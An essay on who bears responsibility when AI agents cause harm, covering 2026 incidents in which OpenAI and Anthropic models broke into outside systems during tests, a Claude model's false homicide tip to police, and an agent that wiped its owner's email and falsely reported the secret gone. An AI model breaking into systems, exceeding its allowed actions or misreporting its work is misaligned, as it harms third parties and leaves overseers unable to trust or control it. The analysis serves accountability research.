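Gabison and Xian think the parties should divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. They rely on the Coase theorem, the idea that people who know their legal rights and can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law first holds liable. A bank that buys thousands of licences may bargain like this, but someone who ticks a box to accept OpenAI's terms doesn't, and the person whose private information the agent leaks isn't part of the bargain.

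The chain of responsibility gets longer when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Gabison and Xian imagine a chemical factory that pays a security company to watch its site. The security company's agent detects a burglar and asks another company's system to send a drone. The drone loses control on the way and falls on a woman's car. Nobody at the factory or either company decided to send it. She sues all three, and each can blame a party further along the chain.

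When courts can't separate the causes of a harm, they have long been able to hold each defendant liable for all of it and leave the defendants to divide the shares among themselves. The car's owner then doesn't have to work out whose software failed. Gabison and Xian also point out that a principal can be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent. The supervision required depends on the job, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

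### What companies said when their own tests went wrong

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain why their models had acted against outside organisations during tests. These cases are unusually revealing because each company had both built the model and run it, so there was no customer to blame, only suppliers, testing partners and the model itself.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 26 August it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic revised its explanation in *Improving our alignment and security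 efforts* (2026) on 31 August, and again in a longer assessment on 9 September.

| Statement | Admission | Explanation | Repair | Denial or distancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its models broke in; the incident "should never have occurred"; it responded poorly to early warnings | The models cheated and rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve; the usual safeguards were off | Helped Hugging Face investigate, kept its largest training run on hold, extended its monitoring | The models took actions "that no human directed" |
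| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude entered three organisations' systems; better checks could have prevented it | A "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the tests connected to the internet | Stopped its security tests, contacted those affected, promised closer monitoring | More an operational failure than a fault in the model |
| Anthropic, 31 August and 9 September | There was a fourth incident; the models had misbehaved; July's claims about them were too strong | The models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way | Began blocking escape attempts as they happened, set rules for partners, agreed to an outside investigation | Its internal security did not contribute |

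OpenAI's August account and Anthropic's accounts of 30 July and 31 August contain no apology, though executives may have apologised elsewhere, or privately to the organisations concerned. A company that expects a lawsuit has some reason to avoid the word "sorry", because a claimant may quote it as a confession. But both companies had already admitted most of what an apology would have conceded, so it is hard to see what they gained by not apologising.

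OpenAI's phrase "no human directed" is accurate as far as anyone has shown, but it describes only the attack. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed in late May that a model was reaching the internet without permission, and the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it had not switched the system on for these tests. It later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

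OpenAI deserves credit for these admissions, which make the August post much more than a refusal. They also show how much control a company can have over an attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI was less forthright in how it presented the incident. It titled the July post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which doesn't reveal whose models caused the incident. In August it called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, and wrote that the risks would need the attention of the whole industry. That may be right, but it somewhat deflects attention from OpenAI's own part in the break-in.

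In its first statement, Anthropic both accepted responsibility and shared it with Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access, and neither company noticed. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have prevented what followed, for example by checking the connections beforehand. It also wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

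The "as if" means that Anthropic accepted the whole job of fixing the problem without conceding that the whole problem was its fault. It attributed this approach to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which software engineers investigate a failure without looking for a culprit, so that people will admit what they did. The approach is also close to that of Goetze and Kiener, who argue that people who are not to blame should still explain the harm and take precautions against a repeat. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. Three days later, it tried to notify the three affected organisations. It couldn't at first reach one of them, and the other two hadn't noticed anything.

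In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it conceded that it had been too quick to accept Claude's own account of its beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident with stronger evidence that the target was real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

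By shifting some of the blame from the misconfigured test to the model's recklessness, Anthropic accepted a larger share of it, because it could share responsibility for the test with Irregular but had trained the model itself. Whether "the AI did it" is an excuse depends on who says it. A customer who says it is accusing the developer, while a developer who says it may be criticising its own work.

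Anthropic was less convincing about its security. On 31 August it wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", because the incidents happened in an outside company's environment. But it conceded in the same post that a major effort to strengthen its defences that spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. Both statements can be true if "internal" is read narrowly, but someone whose data Claude copied has little reason to care whether the mistake was internal in that sense.

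### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some involving American government websites. In the best known, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, although it had seen nobody and the page contained no description.

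According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This is an admission about Anthropic's own instructions, but also a slightly generous reading of them, since a false lead in a murder investigation could well count as destructive.

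Anthropic's general explanation doesn't fit this case well. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Nothing seems to have blocked the model in Philadelphia. The model invented the sighting, but Anthropic was responsible for the vague task, the live internet access and the lack of a rule against filling in forms.

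The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable". They also reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also presents the delay as the authorities' main criticism.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia case had little impact because the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. That was the same kind of luck that spared Nagel's first careless driver, and it doesn't make the instructions any better. Anthropic notified each agency. To address the cause, it also said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring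 worked.

### Ferguson and the task force

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to Brinsa, he told an audience in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed its instructions.

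The records of 2026 support him only in part. The Philadelphia model was told to perform tasks on web pages and performed one. Anthropic's other models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and broke into real ones. But nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. In notes OpenAI published, some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, and in a few cases they refused to join in. The agent at PocketOS broke its written safety rules. Brinsa usefully points out that it never exceeded the access it had been given, and human responsibility is easiest to find in the granting of that access.

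Ferguson's view also doesn't settle which human should answer. If an agent is a tool, the obvious person to blame is its user, which would suit most developers. Ferguson took a similar position in 2024, when he dissented from the commission's action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable just because people could use its product to deceive, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. That is reasonable for fake reviews, where the user wants to deceive, but it helps much less when neither the user nor the developer wanted what the agent did.

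On the day Anthropic published its October report, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Ferguson helps to lead, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). It did not say what would happen to a company that failed.

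The demands for disclosure and repair are clear enough, and both are forms of answerability that don't require fault. "Taking responsibility" is vaguer, since it could mean accepting blame, paying for the damage or just sounding contrite. The warning was aimed at AI companies, so it doesn't cover what their customers owe. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether developers must stop their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

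The task force may fill some of these gaps. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on several subjects, including "model control and accountability". One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

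### In defence of "the model acted unexpectedly"

A company that reports that its model did something unexpected may be telling the truth, and other people need to hear it. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, Anthropic might not have searched its own records that week, and two organisations might still not know that Claude had been inside their systems. The Philadelphia police would probably never have learned who sent the tip, because it was among the spam. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing.

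Officials who treat every such report as an evasion could discourage companies from making them. The task force's warning came after Anthropic had investigated itself and told the agencies involved. It was fair to criticise Anthropic for being slow, but it would be perverse if companies were safer never searching their records and so having nothing to report.

Describing a model in human terms can also be useful. When Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5 "reckless", it was predicting that the model would behave badly in other tests, not asking anyone to punish it. The prediction held in a simulated version of the incident, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An engineer who refused on principle to describe software this way, and called the incident a wiring mistake, would have fixed the internet connection and released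 the same model.

The Mythos 5 case also shows why early reports are only provisional. Anthropic's July account of what Claude believed was sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but it was more favourable to the model than later evidence justified. Correcting it took six weeks, many more records and a set of experiments. A customer whose agent misbehaves usually has none of these, so a small firm's claim that "it acted on its own" is much harder to check.

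"The model acted unexpectedly" becomes a refusal of responsibility when the speaker leaves out what they controlled. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, focuses on the model. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". His wording is rather bland, but it places the incident at OpenAI, and the August account later explained what OpenAI had failed to monitor.

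### The moral crumple zone

When the parties with the most control pass responsibility on, it often ends up with the last person who could have intervened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

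One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise, and they made fatal mistakes. Public accounts focused mostly on those mistakes, even though the system had left the pilots unprepared and then handed them control just as the speed readings failed.

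The best-known case involving AI came a year before Elish's article. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

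The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it had not been designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Some months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

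The law divided responsibility differently. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person convicted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

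Vasquez had more control than "barely controlled" suggests. She had a brake pedal, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the tracing argument, she was to blame for choosing to look at her phone. But she was treated unfairly compared with those who wrote the software, disabled the brakes and decided that one operator was enough. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber knew this when it hired her to do it. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to believe that she alone deserved a criminal record.

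The nearest human is sometimes the right person to hold responsible. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a legal argument that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Gabison and Xian recount that the lawyers said they hadn't thought software capable of "making up cases out of whole cloth". The judge punished both of them and their firm. They had no control over how ChatGPT worked, but checking the cases was part of their job and, unlike Vasquez, who had only seconds to act, they had time to do it. Looking up the cases would have taken a few minutes, and the lawyers defended the filing for weeks after others had questioned it.

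Many users of AI agents will be somewhere between the lawyers and Vasquez. Suppose a clerk's job is to approve the changes an agent proposes to customer accounts, and she receives 300 of them a day. The developer's terms make her employer responsible for what the agent does, and the employer's policy requires her to check every change. If she approves a batch that closes the wrong accounts, the developer can point to its terms and the employer to its policy, and the approval is recorded under her name. In the bank-loan experiments, participants assigned more responsibility to an employee who worked with an AI than to one who worked with a colleague, which suggests that onlookers would be inclined to blame her too.

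Whether that would be fair depends on facts that the record of her click may not contain, such as how long she had to decide, what the screen showed her and what her manager would have said if she had stopped to check. If she had six seconds per change and a summary with no mention of closing anything, her employer had her approve the agent's work without giving her a way to control it.

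## What accountability is missing when nobody accepts responsibility?

After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber paid members of her family, a federal agency explained what had gone wrong, and a court punished the safety operator. For most people who lose something because of an AI agent, no federal agency will investigate. If a company only pays them, they may never find out what happened, whether anyone was at fault, or whether the agent is still doing the same thing to other people.

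### Four gaps in one cancelled payment

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. Suppose a city council uses an agent to manage its housing benefit. The agent confuses a tenant with a woman of the same name who has died, and stops her payments. She falls behind on the rent and loses her flat. Months later, the council pays her what it owed, plus compensation.

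A culpability gap exists if everyone who contributed to the harm has a good excuse, such as being unable to predict or prevent it. Perhaps both records the agent compared were accurate, and no such mix-up had come up in testing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people played a small part in each decision. AI adds more participants, along with the unpredictability that worried Matthias. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a good excuse will take less care.

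Two other philosophers, Simpson and Müller, argued in 2016 that society can live with some culpability gaps. If a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI, as they no longer do for bridges. That disagreement matters less in a case like the tenant's, because phoning someone before treating her as dead is an obvious precaution whether or not AI is involved.

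A moral accountability gap exists when people can't answer others who ask why something happened. The tenant asks her caseworker why the payments stopped, and he can see only "eligibility ended" on his screen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain an AI system's diagnosis. The system itself may make an explanation impossible, or its supplier may keep its workings secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people should want this kind of accountability rather than try to avoid it, because explaining their actions to others helps them understand what they are doing.

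Public officials must also explain themselves to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. When this process fails, there is a public accountability gap. For example, when councillors question the head of housing, she refers them to the contractor that built the agent, and the contractor says the agent's design is a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this problem to a shift of power. Caseworkers once used their own judgement about individual claims, but programmers and data analysts now make many of those choices in advance, often at private companies that voters can't remove. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors that could not or would not explain the failures of American welfare systems they had built.

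The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, arises before anyone gets hurt. People who build or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know but lack the training, motivation or courage to do it. The council's project manager and the contractor each assumed that the other side was checking for wrongful cancellations.

The compensation replaces the tenant's lost income, but it doesn't give her an explanation or protect the next tenant. The example also shows that one gap can close another. If the project manager should have known that checking was her job, she has no good excuse and can be blamed.

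### The wish to punish someone

Suppose the tenant had died after losing her flat. Her brother might want someone to be punished, even if the council had explained everything and repaired the agent. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, people will often find nobody, since a robot can't deserve punishment and the people behind it may have done nothing wrong. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability. One likely reason is that a legislature can make a company pay for harm even when the company was careful, whereas passing a law doesn't make a blameless person deserve punishment.

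People may then punish whoever they can reach. After Herzberg's death, residents of a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, although the vans belonged to Waymo, not Uber. A court under pressure to satisfy the tenant's brother might similarly convict the caseworker, who would become another moral crumple zone.

The brother's anger is a real harm, and a legal system that ignores such anger may lose public trust. But his anger isn't evidence that anyone deserves punishment. If everyone involved was careful, the court should punish no one, even though this leaves the retribution gap open.

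### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, many people are usually responsible, in the sense that they are answerable for it rather than to blame. In his view, a person has to answer for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. This goes further than his earlier proposal, under which people became answerable by volunteering. If people who send out purchasing agents have a duty to guard against fraud, Leah owes Marek an explanation whether she volunteers or not.

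Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who ought to take the children to the beach today, and doesn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Williams's lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting people, and when the child died anyway, the next best thing he could do was answer to the family. The comparison is imperfect because the parent failed to do what was required, whereas the driver took every precaution. Kiener replies that the driver still failed to achieve what the precautions were for. He offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

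Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is divided among these people. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, and neither has less to answer for because the other was involved. A bigger contribution may make someone's duty more pressing, or make them the right person to ask first.

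According to Kiener, an abundance of responsible people creates a practical problem. A victim can't question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that a volunteer solves this by permitting others to single them out. But singling someone out seems only slightly unjust when all they have to do is explain. A company hardly wrongs a well-informed engineer by appointing her to answer the victim's questions, though it would be outrageous to choose one engineer for punishment in the same way.

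The same accident can therefore have many people to explain it even though nobody is to blame. Kiener doubts that anyone would still need blame if a fair system made people answer, except where their answers revealed some fault. The tenant's brother would probably disagree, and so might Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who value blame partly because it gives people a reason to be careful.

One can tell a gap in responsibility from an abundance of it in a real case by listing everyone who contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. If the list has names on it but nobody is explaining what happened, those people are refusing to answer, and it would be fair to make one of them answer. If the list is empty, anyone made to answer would be a scapegoat. Only the people on the list who skipped a precaution they should have taken can fairly be blamed.

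In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, a chat server and wide control over their own virtual computers, then had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to protect a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset the whole email system without its owner's knowledge. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable.

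Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault but leave the question open. They list the researcher who made the request, Ash itself, the owner who hadn't restricted its access, the developers of the software that ran it, and the company that trained its model. This is an abundance of responsibility by Kiener's test, because the four candidates other than Ash all contributed, and at least the owner, the software developers and the company had some duty to guard against an agent destroying its owner's property. Blame is harder to assign because the purpose of the study was to see what would break. An owner who gave an agent the same freedom in a working business would have a much weaker excuse.

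In another test, a researcher got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that one too. Suppose the second agent belonged to a stranger and deleted its owner's files. The person who planted the link would clearly be to blame. The first agent's owner might also have to explain why it shared the link, perhaps to someone they had never heard of.

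Some of these agents also reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. An owner who wants to explain what happened may therefore have only a false record to go on. In that case, the victim doesn't get a true explanation even though the person who ought to answer is willing to.

### A harmful result that no voter could change

A gap can also come from the way a group makes decisions, even if everyone knows who did what. Imagine a nine-member hospital committee deciding whether to let an agent adjust patients' medicines. Under its rules, the hospital will use the agent if a majority thinks it is secure, a majority thinks it is accurate and a majority thinks it is lawful.

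| Members | Secure? | Accurate? | Lawful? | Should the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three nurses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Three managers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee's result | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | Yes |

The hospital uses the agent, which then harms a patient. All nine members thought that the hospital should reject the agent, yet no single member could have changed the result. If one nurse had voted no on everything, the members would still have judged the agent secure and lawful, each by five votes to four. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss this kind of case, known as a discursive dilemma, as one in which it is hard to hold any individual responsible.

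In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person had an action available that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome happens and nobody had such an action.

One of their examples is the decision to spare a prisoner on death row, which in many American states requires the support of both a clemency board and the governor. Suppose the board goes first and refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The governor had no power to overrule the board. The board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused. By this definition, neither is responsible for the execution.

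But the board could have supported the petition, which would have left the decision to the governor alone and made the governor responsible for any execution. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that if people act one after another, and each acts only once, somebody is always responsible at some level. The number of levels needed never exceeds the number of people.

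The hospital committee voted all at once, so this result doesn't apply to it. But the person who wrote its rules should explain why they didn't require a final vote on whether to use the agent, since the committee would have rejected it by nine votes to none.

The definition is too lenient as a test of blame. If nine directors vote unanimously to poison a river, each can truthfully say that the vote would have passed eight to one if they had voted against it. Harry Frankfurt set out the idea that a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise in a 1969 paper, but he did so in order to attack it. In examples of the kind he introduced, a neuroscientist is ready to make a man do something if the man shows any sign of not doing it. The man does it of his own accord, so he seems responsible even though he couldn't have avoided it.

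The directors all supported something terrible, but the hospital's committee members gave honest and perhaps reasonable answers to the questions they were asked. Those answers excuse them better than their inability to change the result does. Closing every formal gap would also have a drawback. Jiang and Naumov report a proof by Braham and van Hees about group decisions like the committee's. If a procedure never leaves a gap and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, one person must be deciding everything.

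### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI agents, no way of assigning responsibility can be acceptable. They start from four axioms:

1. Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can be responsible for it.
2. Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share of responsibility can be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew. Someone who could see only a 20% chance of it can bear at most 20% of the responsibility.
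3. Non-Vacuity: at least one participant must have a share that isn't trivial.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to loops, in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. For example, a doctor might act on an agent's recommendation and report the result, which then affects the agent's next recommendation. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if every agent in a loop has an autonomy of at least 70%, no participant can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 30%.

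In a loop of three participants, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which makes 90% in total. Only participants in the loop affected these outcomes, so nobody else can bear the remaining 10%, and Completeness fails. For a loop of *n* participants, this happens when the least autonomous agent's score is above 1 − 1/*n*, or about 67% for three participants. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

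Tibebu and Shemtaga work through some invented systems. A hospital's diagnostic and treatment agents score 17.5%, far below the threshold, and a group of trading agents scores 62.1%, just below it. A system with no loop is never affected, however autonomous its agents are. They also generated 3,000 random systems, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicts. As they acknowledge, this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself, not how real agents behave.

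Under the formula, adding participants to a loop raises the threshold, because each one adds another allowance of responsibility. Agents in a loop of ten can have up to 90% autonomy. This is odd, because people usually worry that responsibility gets harder to assign as more people become involved.

The proof is also weak where it treats not knowing what an agent will do as not knowing what will happen. People may be unable to predict which of ten ways an agent will use to destroy a database, yet still be able to predict that the data will be lost. An intermediate formula in the appendix accounts for how likely the outcome was anyway, but the final limit on foresight does not.

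Even if the proof were sound, a critic could avoid its conclusion by rejecting an axiom. Completeness is the easiest to give up. It treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, so Kiener's reasons for thinking that Carol and Dan each answer for the whole crash are also reasons to reject it. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing the legal rule that makes each defendant liable for the whole harm, but under that rule two defendants' shares add up to 200%. Completeness also rules out pure accidents, for which nobody deserves blame.

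A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound as well as Completeness. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at someone. If the victim dies, the Foreseeability Bound makes him at most 17% responsible, because the chance of death was one in six. That is absurd, and the example involves no AI and no loop. The axiom wrongly limits a person's blame for risking a harm to the probability of that harm. A critic should instead ask whether the person could foresee that kind of harm and had a good enough reason to risk it.

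Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility would disappear if Attributability required only that the group as a whole had caused the outcome. This alternative may suit traditions that treat responsibility as collective, but a victim who wants an explanation still needs a particular person to give it.

### Agents without owners

So far, it has always been possible to find someone who built, deployed or used the agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They expect such cases to become common, and note that living owners may also hide behind anonymous companies or decentralised networks.

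When an owner dies, their property normally passes to someone else. Someone who inherits a dangerous dog has to deal with it, and courts could treat an inherited agent the same way. If the owner is hidden, a responsible person exists but the victim can't find them. The hardest case is an agent that strangers assembled from free software and that nobody now controls.

Leibo and colleagues propose giving some agents a limited form of legal personhood, modeled on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is far away or hidden, so courts allow people to sue the ship itself and can sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. This doesn't require anyone to believe that ships are conscious. Similarly, an agent could hold money, make contracts and be sued without gaining the other rights that people have.

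Another proposal draws on Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a fund to do business with and be liable only up to the value of that fund. Similarly, a modern agent might need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or cancel its registration, and other businesses would then refuse to deal with it.

One objection is that this would protect the people behind the agent. Suppose a firm registers a trading agent with $50,000, and the agent causes $2 million in losses. If the law copies the Roman limit, the victims share $50,000, while the firm keeps any profit the agent had already paid it and can register another agent. Desai and Riedl had a similar worry about treating software as a legal person.

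Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they compare to "phoenix companies" that close to escape their debts and reopen under another name. They note that an agent could copy itself even more easily. Their remedies include identities that nobody can transfer, permanent records of which agent created which, and restrictions on new agents from operators whose earlier agents caused harm. These would make it harder to start again, but they wouldn't help the victims who were owed $2 million.

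A ship is also better security than an agent's bank account, because the ship itself is valuable, while an account can be emptied overnight. Suing a ship doesn't usually stop a claimant from also suing its owner. If agents followed that rule, claimants would be paid from the fund first and could still sue the owner for the rest, which would answer most of the objection. If an agent has no owner, the fund could only help, because there is no owner for it to protect.

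But it would supply only money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that legal devices such as "electronic personhood" can distract from the moral responsibility of the people involved. Leibo and colleagues suggest that penalties could deter agents that have money to lose, and cite an argument that punishing a machine may satisfy people's need for justice. It might for some victims, but the tenant's brother would probably get little comfort from a court canceling a program's registration.

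An explanation would have to come from people who can investigate. Even an agent with no owner needs servers, and most use a language model from one of a few companies. The companies providing the servers and models didn't give the agent its task, so they may owe little for the first harm it does. But they may have records of its activity, and they can usually cut it off. If they keep it running after a victim has told them what it is doing, its lack of an owner doesn't excuse them.

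## What would make principals accept responsibility?

A principal who can't predict or stop a particular mistake still decides whether to use an agent, which jobs to give it and how often. Leah could have let her agent buy groceries and bought the cello herself. A firm that runs an agent 10,000 times a day instead of 1,000 should expect about ten times as many accidents, even if it can't predict which runs will go wrong. Principals therefore have a good deal of control over the total harm, and making them pay for that harm gives them a reason to use their control.

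### Using the agent less

Economists distinguish the care people take from their activity level, which is how much of a risky thing they do. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that the two rules can produce the same care but different activity levels.

Suppose a firm's agent settles billing disputes and earns the firm $3 per task. Once in 5,000 tasks, it does $40,000 of damage to a stranger, an average of $8 per task. Checking each task would cost 50 cents and cut the accidents to one in 10,000 tasks and the average harm to $4.

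If the firm never has to pay for the harm its agent causes, it skips a 50-cent check that would prevent $4 of harm. Under negligence, a court would find skipping the check careless because the check costs less than the harm it prevents. The firm therefore pays for the check and owes nothing when the agent harms someone anyway. It keeps running the agent because it earns $2.50 per task, while strangers still lose $4. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay that $4, so it would lose $1.50 on every task and stop running the agent.

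| Rule | What the firm does | Firm's profit per task | Average loss to strangers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the agent without the check | $3.00 | $8.00 | −$5.00 |
| Negligence | Runs the agent with the check | $2.50 | $4.00 | −$1.50 |
| Strict liability | Stops using the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Some risky tasks remain profitable under strict liability. If the task earned $6, the firm would run the check, pay for the accidents and still make $1.50.

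A court could in theory find the firm negligent for using the agent, much as Porter blames principals who expose others to a risk for no good purpose. Courts rarely do this because they would have to work out what each use was worth to the firm. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the firm, which already knows most of the figures. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes strict liability as moving risk from society to the companies that hope to profit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that companies that expect to pay have a reason to look for dangers before they release a system.

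### Where the sums go wrong

The example assumes that the firm can pay for all the damage. A firm with only $10,000 can't lose more than that, so under strict liability, if it runs the check, it expects to pay $1 per task in damages instead of $4. It still makes $1.50 per task, so it carries on. Any firm with less than $25,000 would do the same, and one with less than $5,000 wouldn't even pay for the check. Many small businesses that use agents, and some start-ups that build them, could be in this position if the damage were large enough.

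It also assumes that victims can find out who harmed them. If only half of them can trace the damage to the firm, the firm expects to pay $2 per task and makes a profit of 50 cents. A court could correct for this by doubling what the firm pays when a victim does identify it. Law professor Gabriel Weil has similarly proposed that courts award extra damages when an accident does modest harm but comes close to a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

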